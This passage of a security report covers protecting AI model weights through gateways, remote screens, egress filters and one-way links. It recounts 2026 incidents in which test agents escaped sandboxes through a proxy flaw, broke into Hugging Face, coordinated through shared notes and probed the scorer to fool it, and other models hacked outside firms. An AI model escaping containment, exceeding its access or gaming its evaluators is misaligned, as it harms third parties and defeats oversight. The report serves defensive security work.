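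RAND's SL3 caps, by comparison, allow at most 170 people to run arbitrary code on the weights, work with them directly or copy them, even if nobody holds two of those permissions. A lab would also need machines for the staff who run its networks and login systems, so it would need more than 170, but probably hundreds rather than tens of thousands.

Microsoft has also been strengthening its logins. A phishing-resistant login relies on a secret key that works only with the genuine service, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put coverage at 99.6% of employees and devices in November 2025, and Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gave 99.97% of user/device pairs in July 2026. These figures measure what the company deployed, not how many attacks it stopped. At a company with 300,000 such pairs, the remaining 0.03% would be 90 pairs without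 this protection, any one of which could be enough for an attacker.

### One gateway for everyone

Without a jump server, administrators connect straight to hundreds or thousands of machines, and each machine has to be able to judge who is calling. With one, the protected machines accept administrative connections from a single place. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The administrator logs in on the workstation and asks for access to a particular machine, giving a reason.
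2. The gateway checks the person, the workstation and whether someone has approved the request.
3. The gateway opens its own connection to the machine and relays the administrator's commands, so the two never connect directly.
4. The gateway records the session and closes it when the time runs out.

NCSC recommends this kind of brokered connection for outside suppliers who need to reach industrial equipment, and advises putting the gateway in its own buffer network. If suppliers share one well-maintained gateway, the operator has fewer entry points to patch and monitor. If one supplier is compromised, the operator can cut it off and leave the others connected. NCSC also recommends that the protected side start every connection, so that no entry point accepts connections from outside.

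A jump server can't make an untrusted laptop safe. The NCSC calls the belief that it can a common misconception. The server receives a valid login and valid commands whether they come from the administrator or from malware on the administrator's computer, so it would record a theft without stopping it.

Protecting the weights also depends on closing other ways in. Servers, switches and storage systems usually have separate management connections, which administrators use to configure or restart them. NCSC warns against connecting all of these to a single management network. A lab could build a strong enclave around its weights and still leave attackers a route in through the network that manages the enclave's equipment. NCSC recommends a separate jump server for each layer, with different credentials, so that a login for the outer systems doesn't work on the inner ones.

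### Why attackers like gateways

A jump server is useful because everything sensitive passes through it, which also makes it a target. An attacker who controls this gateway can watch sessions, alter commands and open new connections that look legitimate. NCSC warns that gateways in industrial networks are high-value targets for this reason, and that an insecure one can give attackers a lasting foothold. The gateway also has to accept connections from less trusted networks, so attackers can reach it before anything else.

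On 30 December 2024 the US Treasury told Congress in a letter that an intruder had got into some staff workstations and reached unclassified documents through a remote-support service run by an outside company, BeyondTrust. The intruder had obtained a key securing the cloud service, which technicians used to support Treasury staff, and had used it to override the service's security. BeyondTrust had told the department about the compromised key on 8 December. The department blamed a group backed by the Chinese state.

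Dedicated workstations for the Treasury's own administrators wouldn't have helped, because the intruder didn't need to impersonate any of them. NCSC's advice on suppliers fits this case better: a supplier should be able to reach only the equipment it supports, and only while someone is working on an open support request. RAND's SL3 rule for weights is simpler and bars third-party services from access altogether. A lab that followed it could not put a supplier's cloud service in charge of the gateway to its weights.

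An intruder used a contractor's login to get into the network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, and went on to take the most sensitive files. Krebs on Security (2016) gives the chronology from an investigation by the majority staff of a House committee. On 7 May 2014 the intruder logged in posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks, then installed malware and left a way back in. OPM was already watching a different intruder, after a federal warning in March that data was leaving its network. When that intruder put keyloggers on the workstations of several database administrators, OPM decided to act, and removed them on 27 May. It hadn't noticed the intruder with the KeyPoint login, who stayed in the network.

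That intruder copied security clearance files covering 21.5 million people in July and August 2014. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 4.2 million personnel records were stolen in December from an Interior Department data centre connected to OPM's systems. The fingerprints of 5.6 million people were stolen in March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April 2015, more than 11 months after the login.

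OPM had let people log in remotely without a second factor, although federal rules had long required one. The committee concluded that two-factor login, which the agency adopted in early 2015, would have prevented the intruder's continued access. The committee also couldn't establish exactly how the attackers first got in, largely because the agency had kept poor records of activity on its systems. A well-run gateway would have addressed both the missing second factor and the poor records.

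Encryption would have helped less. Andy Ozment, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, argued that attackers with network credentials could have read encrypted data anyway, according to PBS's *Officials say security lapses left system open to hackers*. Attackers with credentials for an inference server could likewise read encrypted weights stored there.

Twelve years after the KeyPoint login, outsiders again used borrowed credentials, this time to reach Claude Mythos Preview. They got only the use of the model, but a contractor's login that led to administrative access would be much more serious.

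### Limiting what a stolen login can do

A defender should assume that an attacker will eventually obtain some administrator's login. The easiest precaution is to make sure that the login usually carries no special permissions. Under "just-in-time" access, administrators request permissions for a particular job, and the permissions lapse afterwards. The UK Cabinet Office's *Principle of least privilege* limits a privileged session to 12 hours and ends it sooner if the user logs out of the laptop.

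Short sessions help only if an attacker can't start a new one. With a 12-hour limit, the attacker at OPM would have had to log in again several hundred times in those 11 months, which would have been only a nuisance to someone with a working password. If each login also requires a key that never leaves the registered workstation, a stolen password is useless and a stolen session soon expires. The attacker then has to control the workstation and act while its owner is logged in.

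Requiring a second person's approval makes that harder still. The approver should see the exact change, because permission to "log in for maintenance" allows almost anything once the session is open. The approver also has to work from a dedicated workstation. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the administrator's computer can break into the approver's ordinary laptop and approve the request. RAND's SL4 rule of a day's delay on sensitive code changes would also be useful here.

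NCSC accepts emergency "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual controls during safety incidents, but wants any attempt to use one to trigger the highest level of alarm. A lab might reasonably keep such an account for the cooling system, where delay could damage equipment. It is harder to justify one for the weights, because an outage there costs money, but a thief could fake an outage to get around the controls.

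Session recording lets investigators work out who typed which command, provided that administrators don't share accounts and can't edit the recordings. But copying two terabytes of weights over a gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, so a review the next morning would come too late to stop the theft. To prevent it, the gateway has to cut off suspicious sessions while they are running.

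Security specialists disagree about whether to put two gateways from different makers in a row, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the other. NCSC strongly criticizes doing this with firewalls. In its experience, the second firewall almost always adds cost and maintenance for little or no benefit, and most systems don't need to worry about an attacker able to exploit two unknown flaws. Microsoft similarly warns against "expense in depth", meaning adding more of the same familiar controls after they stop helping.

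This is good advice for most organisations but weaker for model weights, because a lab aiming for SL4 or SL5 has to plan for an attacker with two unknown flaws. NCSC's advice also dates from 2019, and AI has since made flaws much quicker to find and exploit. A jump server does a more complicated job than a simple firewall, so its code has more room for mistakes. A second gateway from another maker therefore seems worthwhile directly in front of the weights, as long as the lab has enough staff to patch both promptly. The two gateways need different logins, or one stolen password will open both.

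### Which attackers this stops

The workstation and gateway together should stop almost all attackers in RAND's OC1 and OC2 categories, because these attackers depend heavily on stolen passwords, malicious emails and neglected software, and the two controls block most of those routes. They should also stop most outside groups in OC3, including any with no better plan than the one that worked against LastPass. This is a judgment, and it assumes that the lab has no forgotten route that bypasses the gateway.

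The gateway and workstations would slow an OC4 group and give the lab more chances to notice it, but they might not keep it out. The intruder who took OPM's clearance files, in a breach widely attributed to hackers working with the Chinese government, got in with a contractor's login. That shows attackers will use an easy route when they have one, but not that a leading state group would give up without one. It could look for an unknown flaw in the gateway, tamper with the workstations before delivery or go after the people who manage them. An OC5 operation could probably do several of these at once, and a lab should not count on a gateway to hold it off.

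Neither control does much about an administrator who decides to steal the weights. The workstation confirms that the right person is using the right machine, and the gateway confirms that this person has permission, but a malicious administrator would pass both checks. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside the criminal groups, so a lab could implement both controls perfectly and still fall short of SL3.

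Limiting what even a legitimate session can do helps protect against insiders. If a second person must give approval, a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. If no administrative command can read out the weights, the thief must first get approval for a change that adds one. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* starts with prevention, adds monitoring where prevention isn't possible or desirable, and calls for the ability to audit in every case. That order matters a great deal for weights, because an audit can identify the administrator who took them but can't undo the theft.

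## Can staff work with the weights through a remote screen they cannot copy from?

A remote screen protects weights well but is much less effective for short secrets. Locked-down workstations suit the small group of administrators, but RAND's SL3 caps also allow up to 100 researchers to run their own code next to the weights. A lab can keep the weights and that code on a server inside the enclave and send each researcher only an image of the screen.

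### What the researcher's computer receives

A virtual desktop runs on a central server and sends the user's laptop only a compressed image of the screen. The laptop sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. When a researcher opens a file, the server reads it and draws the window. The file never reaches the laptop, so someone who steals the laptop doesn't get it.

The main benefit of a remote screen for a lab is that researchers can keep their usual debugging and interpretability tools, which the lab would otherwise have to rebuild around narrow interfaces. But researchers can still open the weights, which breaks RAND's SL3 rule that nobody may read a copy directly. The lab therefore assumes that a screen is too slow a channel for stealing the weights.

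Remote browser isolation applies the same method to the web. As Techzine's *QR codes bypass browser isolation for malicious C2 communication* explains, the user's web requests go to a browser in the cloud or in a virtual machine, which runs the page's scripts and sends back a stream of pixels. This protects the user's computer from the web. A lab that uses virtual desktops to protect its servers' data from researchers' laptops has reason to use browser isolation too, because malware that reaches a laptop from a web page can watch the virtual desktop and type into it.

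Some isolation products send more than pixels. Menlo Security's *Considerations on Closing the Browser Security Gap, Part 5* describes one that filters the page in the cloud and mirrors its structure to the user. That may well make browsing smoother, but a lab that wants only pixels to cross the boundary has to check that the product works that way.

### Closing the other ways out

Remote-desktop software usually has features that make the distant server feel like a local computer. Most of them move data, so the lab has to turn them off.

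| Feature | What it can carry out | What turning it off costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared clipboard | Text, images and often whole files | Researchers retype error messages |
| File transfer and shared drives | Any file the researcher can open | Results need a reviewed way out |
| Printing | Documents, on paper or as files | Little, for most research |
| Device redirection, which connects a USB drive or phone on the laptop to the server | As much as the device holds | Headsets and login keys need exceptions |
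| Screenshots and screen recording on the laptop | An exact copy of whatever is on display | Bug reports become harder to write |

In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting or blocking clipboard copying, printing and screen capture in remote-access environments, and monitoring every exception. The server's internet access needs the same attention, because a researcher who can upload files from inside the virtual desktop can get data out without using any of those methods.

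A lab could let researchers paste text in while stopping them from copying anything out. This would spare them a lot of annoyance, but it would also let someone bring in code that no second person had approved. Even with the clipboard disabled in both directions, a patient intruder can type in a program, so the lab has to control which programs the virtual desktop will run.

Blocking screenshots also depends on software on the laptop, which its owner or an intruder may control. This is a good reason to bar personal computers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, even where a remote-desktop connection would work. With these measures in place, the screen image still leaves the server, and no laptop setting can stop someone from photographing it with a phone.

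### How much a screen can carry

Suppose a researcher fills the screen with the raw contents of the weights file, written out as letters and digits, and photographs it. A screen with 60 lines of 100 characters shows 6,000 characters. Each byte takes two characters, so one photo captures 3,000 bytes. At one photo every two seconds, with no breaks, a terabyte takes:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,500 bytes per second ≈ 667 million seconds ≈ 21 years

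A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take 42 years. Nobody will steal a frontier model this way.

A page of source code is about 3,000 characters, and someone can photograph it in two seconds. A training pipeline of 30,000 lines would take 500 photos, or about 17 minutes. A typical 256-bit decryption key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, so a lab should never let one appear on a screen.

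Someone could copy data faster than a person photographing the screen with a phone. They might write a program that changes the page 30 times a second and film the result. Malware on the laptop could read the incoming picture directly, at up to the speed of the connection that delivers it. The table assumes a connection of 10 megabits per second, which is plausible for a busy virtual desktop.

| Method | Bytes per second | Time for one terabyte | Time for a page of code |
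|---|---|---|---|
| One photo of text every two seconds | 1,500 | 21 years | 2 seconds |
| Film of 30 pages of text a second | 90,000 | 129 days | A thirtieth of a second |
| Every bit of the picture stream | 1.25 million | 9 days | Almost none |

The last row is an upper bound that no real attack would reach, since the software compresses the picture and discards detail, and a screen that flickered for nine days ought to attract attention. But it shows that "only pixels leave" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a video stream is a data connection, and the faster it is, the less it protects the weights.

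An attacker who controlled 100 researchers' laptops, each streaming at the full 10 megabits per second, could in theory cut the nine days to a little over two hours. A lab should therefore cap the total bandwidth of all its virtual desktops as well as the bandwidth of each one, and end any session whose picture keeps changing rapidly for hours. With those limits, the remote screen is a strong control for weights.

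### Passing instructions through the picture

The best-known demonstration that a picture can carry data came from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. *Mandiant devised a technique to bypass browser isolation using QR codes* (Paganini, 2024) describes how malware already on a user's computer can still receive orders from its controller despite browser isolation. Such malware normally receives its orders through web traffic. Isolation interferes with this because only the image of a page reaches the computer, so Mandiant put the orders in the image.

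The method was slow, at about 438 bytes a second. A 323-kilobyte program took more than 12 minutes to arrive. At that rate a terabyte would take 72 years, but a 3,000-byte page of code would take seven seconds. Mandiant was trying to show that the channel worked, so a more determined engineer could probably make it faster.

The demonstrated weakness would let data out through a virtual desktop, because the picture travels from the protected server to the outside. In browser isolation, the picture travels from the web to the company's computer, so the weakness lets an attacker's commands in.

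Mandiant still recommends browser isolation as strong protection against other attacks, such as phishing and malicious pages that exploit the browser. Paganini adds that website reputation checks and tools that scan outgoing traffic for sensitive data still hinder the attacker. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2024) responded to the finding with an alert recommending layered defences and regular testing.

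Reemo, which sells isolation software, points out that the attack works against certain implementations and urges customers to reconsider their choice of design. Reemo stands to gain from that advice, but the products do differ. Before buying a product, a lab could ask the supplier to run Mandiant's test against it.

### Flaws in the desktop software itself

Capacity estimates assume that the software sends only the picture, as designed. But remote users connect through a gateway, and attackers have repeatedly found flaws in gateway software. In 2023 they exploited one in NetScaler, which many companies place in front of Citrix virtual desktops. The flaw let them take over sessions employees had already opened, without a password or a second login factor.

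Comcast said intruders used the flaw to take data on nearly 36 million customers, including usernames and scrambled passwords. They gained access less than ten days after Citrix published a fix. US agencies reported that a ransomware group had also used the flaw against Boeing's parts and distribution business. Citrix advised customers to end all open sessions as well as install the update, because an intruder could otherwise keep using a session taken over earlier.

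An intruder in a researcher's session could see and run whatever the researcher can, but would still have to get the weights out through the screen image. An escape from the virtual desktop into the server that runs it would be more serious. The intruder might then reach other users' desktops, since several normally share one server, or find a network connection not meant for users. Researchers broke out of virtual machines this way at a 2025 hacking contest, using flaws in VMware's widely used software. Broadcom, which owns VMware, then patched the flaws. A lab should at least keep the servers that host enclave desktops separate from those that serve the rest of the company.

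RAND's SL4 hardware relays only a few kinds of request, which leaves little room for virtual desktops next to the weights. The SL5 draft leaves even less, because it bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves. Such desktops are therefore best treated as an SL3 measure, useful against criminals and most insiders but not reliable against a leading state group.

### Secrets that fit on one screen

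A remote screen does little to protect secrets short enough to photograph, as a criminal case in Taiwan shows. Chen Li-ming was an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC before he joined Tokyo Electron, one of its equipment suppliers. In May 2025, according to the news site Domino Theory, Chen visited a TSMC employee at home. The employee opened a file of company secrets remotely on a laptop and let Chen photograph it.

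In August 2023 another TSMC employee had opened a file about the company's 2-nanometre manufacturing process on a work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, and Chen had photographed that too. A third employee used an unsuspecting colleague's password to get into the company database and sent Chen pictures of files about a still more advanced process.

Newsday reports that the court found Chen passed the material on to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids as a TSMC supplier. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and the three employees to two to six years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected two of the appeals in July.

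The court's account doesn't show which copying controls TSMC had, but blocking the clipboard, printing and file transfer would not have stopped a phone camera. Banning remote access would have prevented the leak at the employee's home, and banning phones in meeting rooms the one at headquarters. The court's sentences may deter others, but whoever has the photographs can still use them.

AI developers have many secrets of this size. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that some algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, can leak through "a brief conversation or an observed screen". Insights lack the "size defense" of weights, which are too large to leak this way. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have leaked it.

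Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. However, the insight can improve every model that person trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, stealing a year's worth of insights would be like getting nearly three times as many chips.

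The thief may not need an accomplice either. In a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts, about half of which took under 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, sponsored the study, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. But a researcher working on a train or in a café is plainly easy to watch.

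Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate ladder of five security levels for insights. The levels match the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights, and the rules for screens and remote work tighten at each step:

| Insight level | Examples of rules that affect remote screens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | No personal computers; limits on clipboard, printing and screen capture; no view of screens through windows |
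| 4 | Remote work only from approved fixed locations; privacy filters; checks on people leaving secure workspaces |
| 5 | No remote work on the most protected insights; all work in approved secure sites |

Their main remedy is to compartmentalise the secrets so that each person can see only some of them. Someone who photographs the screen then gets one technique instead of the lab's whole method. This makes work harder for AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from several teams. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

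The 20 experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth it. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, was necessary or cost-effective, while most of those with an intelligence background considered it essential for defending against states. Both groups largely accepted that the measures would be expensive and disruptive.

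Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Virtual desktops suit this approach well because researchers could do most of their work remotely and go to a phone-free room for the few techniques that would really help a competitor.

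## How much can escape through a filtered internet connection?

Given enough time, all of the weights could escape through a filtered connection. A remote screen keeps files on the server, but this doesn't protect them if the server can send them elsewhere. Many research servers are connected to the internet so that researchers can download software and datasets. Companies usually filter the traffic leaving their networks, called egress, rather than block it entirely.

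A filter limits where data can go, but not how much goes there. An intruder who finds one usable destination can send out two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

### How a filter decides what may leave

Computers send data in packets, small chunks that each carry a destination address and a port number, which indicates the type of service the packet is for. A firewall at the edge of the network checks the address and port against a list of rules. Many companies block known malicious destinations and let everything else out. Under a "default deny" policy, the firewall drops every outbound packet unless a rule permits it. The permitted destinations make up the allowlist.

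Allowlists based on addresses are imprecise, because a large hosting company may serve thousands of customers' websites from the same few addresses. Permitting one site can therefore permit others. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a proxy, a server that makes requests on other machines' behalf. The machines inside can't connect to the internet directly. They send requests to the proxy, which checks them and fetches the files over its own connection. A proxy can allow sites by name, permit downloads while refusing uploads, and log what each machine requested.

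Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can see the site's name and the number of bytes, but not the contents. If a company installs its own certificate on its machines, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on. Passwords and files then pass through the proxy in readable form, which makes it a much more attractive target for attackers.

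Name lookups also need a filter. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up its address in the domain name system. If the lab's own name server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. The query therefore leaves the network even if the firewall would block the connection that follows. This path is too slow to be much use for stealing terabytes, but it could easily carry a decryption key. A lab can close it by letting only the proxy look up outside names.

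| Control | What it checks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall with default deny | Destination address and port | Data sent to anyone who shares an approved address |
| Proxy | Site name, type of request, amount of data | Anything inside encrypted traffic to an approved site |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | The contents as well | Files that the sender encrypted beforehand |
| Restricted name lookups | Which names machines may ask about | Data sent to approved names |

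These controls work well against ordinary malware, which usually reports to a server its author runs, one that no sensible allowlist would include. They work less well against someone who can use an approved service or break into the proxy.

### Approved services have other customers

Suppose a lab allows connections to a cloud storage provider so that staff can fetch datasets. An intruder can copy files to their own account with the same provider, because the address, port and site name all match the filter's rule. Code-hosting sites and public software registries have the same problem, since anyone can publish there.

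In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes an example from two months earlier. Some of its research environments could browse the web through a cache with central rules, which OpenAI had approved as a way to read the web. On 26 May, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software) used that cache to write files to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They had found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. Within an hour they also had a relay running on Hugging Face that forwarded their requests to other websites. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July breach.

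Data left Hugging Face in a similar way in July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which found that the intruding agents sent results out of its servers through Hugging Face's public interface and datasets the agents controlled. OpenAI lists credentials and some private data among the losses. Filtering by destination would have helped little, because Hugging Face could hardly block its own product.

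In the third case, the approved traffic was a download. During a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing this was part of a simulation. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic believes that one of these systems, a security firm's malware scanner, treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The firm's credentials leaked through the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the firm's systems. Allowing software downloads also allows strangers' code to run inside the network unless someone checks it first.

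A lab can narrow all of these routes. It can allow access only to its own account on an approved storage service, although that usually requires a proxy that decrypts traffic. It can forbid uploads, though even a download request carries a little text that the sender chose. A better rule is to approve only destinations where outsiders can't open an account, but that would exclude most of the internet services that researchers like.

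### How OpenAI's agents got out

The filter can also fail, since a proxy has flaws like any other software. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran their commands in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have.

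In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment highly isolated. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had internet access for this purpose. The isolation therefore depended on Artifactory using its connection only to download packages.

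On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet. They found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into its production servers. This mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but also GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face later found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared to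 be connected with the tests.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by an automated attacker between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute for four and a half days. Most of them failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). An automated attacker can easily try again after a failure, so a filter has to withstand thousands of attempts.

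The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 agents joining the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they could all write files to the same Artifactory server, so they left notes there to share what they had found, and an agent that discovered a way out could tell the rest.

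Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI says its scorer didn't run the check the agents were guarding against, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

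| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal team notices some disallowed access, but the incident-response leaders don't learn how much it matters |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to the security test and advise that the test needn't stop |
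| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes Artifactory, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds it, blocks the known flaws and informs JFrog |
| 7 July | | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
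| 19 July | A tool flags unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |

The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on 6 July. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, as a competent security team would after an incident, but agents still got through less than 47 hours later.

OpenAI took 12 days after the agents escaped to work out what the agents had done, and Hugging Face spotted the intrusion first. Even a connection of 100 megabits per second could carry about 13 terabytes in that time, so a filter without a working alarm gives an intruder enough time to steal the weights.

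OpenAI says its newly installed monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but an alarm is much easier to design after the incident it is meant to catch. The monitoring would also do nothing about a human intruder.

### Did any weights leave?

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports any theft of model weights, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly rule it out. It says the incident had no impact on its customer data or on the functionality and availability of its products, a statement that doesn't cover weights.

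The sandboxes ran the agents' commands and didn't need to hold the weights, so escaping from one didn't give the agents access to the weights. But on 19 July the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster that supported the sandbox virtual machines, and they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

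The weights probably were not copied out in July. The agents were trying to pass a test, and several terabytes of outgoing traffic would be hard to miss in an investigation that took weeks and involved outside firms. The largest file OpenAI mentions is a 731-megabyte dataset, which agents brought into its environment through Artifactory. A trillion-weight model is about 2,700 times as large. These facts are less reassuring about what a person who wanted the weights could have done with the same access and the same 12 days.

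### What the labs changed

OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from this type of sandbox, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. It said it was accepting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Its longer-term plan includes a short list of approved destinations and two layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so an agent that breaks through the inner layer should still face the outer one. Under the plan, high-risk work cannot reach the internet, even indirectly through another service, except for a cached service for specific tasks. Other controls should stop a compromised machine from rewriting its own network rules, and alarms should flag unusually large transfers.

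JFrog fixed the flaws in Artifactory, and Willison (2026) points out that the release notes credit OpenAI with eight of them. The title of JFrog's statement, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), amounts to an argument for quick repairs. Quick repairs are good, but a flaw can't be repaired until somebody finds it, and in this case the agents found it first.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found break-ins at three organisations from the misconfigured environment of its testing partner, Irregular. No filter failed, and Anthropic's instructions had told the models that there was no internet connection. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observed in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have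 caught the incidents.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and, by default, to allow only one outside connection, to the interface through which they use the model. In a wider effort that had already begun in April, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some internal services that many systems shared.

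Meta disclosed a similar failure in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same testing company, gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. As at Anthropic, nobody knew the connection was open. RAND's SL4 test for isolation would probably have detected it.

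### An air gap or a better filter?

Some outside experts concluded that filtering isn't enough. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach (2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*), "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said that developers should definitely consider an air gap. Both work for companies that sell security, but they have a good case for this kind of test, because a hacking benchmark uses a known set of software that staff can load beforehand, without a live connection.

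An agent's sandbox is difficult to air-gap because it has to exchange messages with the inference servers that run the model, which is why Anthropic's rule for testers still permits one connection. For a true air gap, the developer would have to put those servers, and therefore a copy of the weights, on the isolated side too. That is feasible for a few dangerous tests, but it creates another copy of the weights to guard.

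The July incident is weaker evidence against filtering in general than it first appears. On 9 July, OpenAI's default-deny network rule blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. The agent got out through Artifactory, the exception to that rule.

Artifactory was a bad choice of exception because it had its own internet connection, stored files that agents could write, and could run added scripts. Until early July, many research environments also shared a single login to it. Its connection apparently reached far beyond the package registries it needed, since the first outside page the agents opened was a public bug tracker. A simple firewall outside Artifactory, permitting only the registries, would have blocked that page. The fix would have been incomplete, because outsiders can publish on a registry, but the agents could have reached far fewer sites.

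A lab could also keep the package server off the internet. Staff would choose the packages, check them and copy them to a plain server that the sandboxes can read from but not write to. An agent that took over this server would still be inside the network, with no shared place to leave messages telling other agents about it. Researchers who need a new package would have to wait for somebody to add it. The delay would matter little for a test or a large training run, where the list of software changes slowly, but it would irritate people doing exploratory work, who may want several new packages a day.

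The product was only part of the problem. Any useful filter has exceptions, and people ask for them to get convenient services, which tend to be complicated. A proxy also has to process whatever both sides send it, so it can be attacked from inside and outside. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A single proxy now looks like a weak boundary against anyone with access to such agents, and that will soon include many criminals.

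A careful filter should still stop most attackers in OC1 and OC2, and it makes theft harder for criminal groups in OC3, if the lab approves only a few destinations and controls them. A lab should not count on it against a leading state group, which will probably know of or find a flaw in the proxy that the lab doesn't know about.

The allowlist of internet sites for the enclave that holds the weights should be empty. RAND's SL3 already bars third-party services from access to the weights, and software can enter the enclave through the same reviewed internal route as the lab's own code. A filtered internet connection then belongs in the research environment outside the enclave, where a leak would expose source code and credentials. These are serious losses, but a lab can replace stolen credentials.

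An inference server can't have an empty list of allowed destinations, because its answers have to reach customers. The lab can let the server connect only to the lab's own gateway, but the gateway sends text to anyone with an account, including a thief who has signed up. Destination rules can't distinguish the thief from other customers, so the remaining protection has to come from limiting what the server can send and how much.

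## When does a one-way connection help?

A one-way connection helps with jobs that need no reply. A lab can use one to load training data into an enclave or copy logs out of it, and an intruder can't reverse the flow by hacking the computers at either end. A lab can't serve customers this way, because requests have to go in and answers have to come out.

A data diode enforces a one-way connection with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. OpenAI's agents escaped in July by exploiting a proxy. A proxy or firewall is a computer that applies rules, so an attacker who controls it can change them. A diode has no such rules to change because its physical parts determine the direction.

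### A light at one end and a sensor at the other

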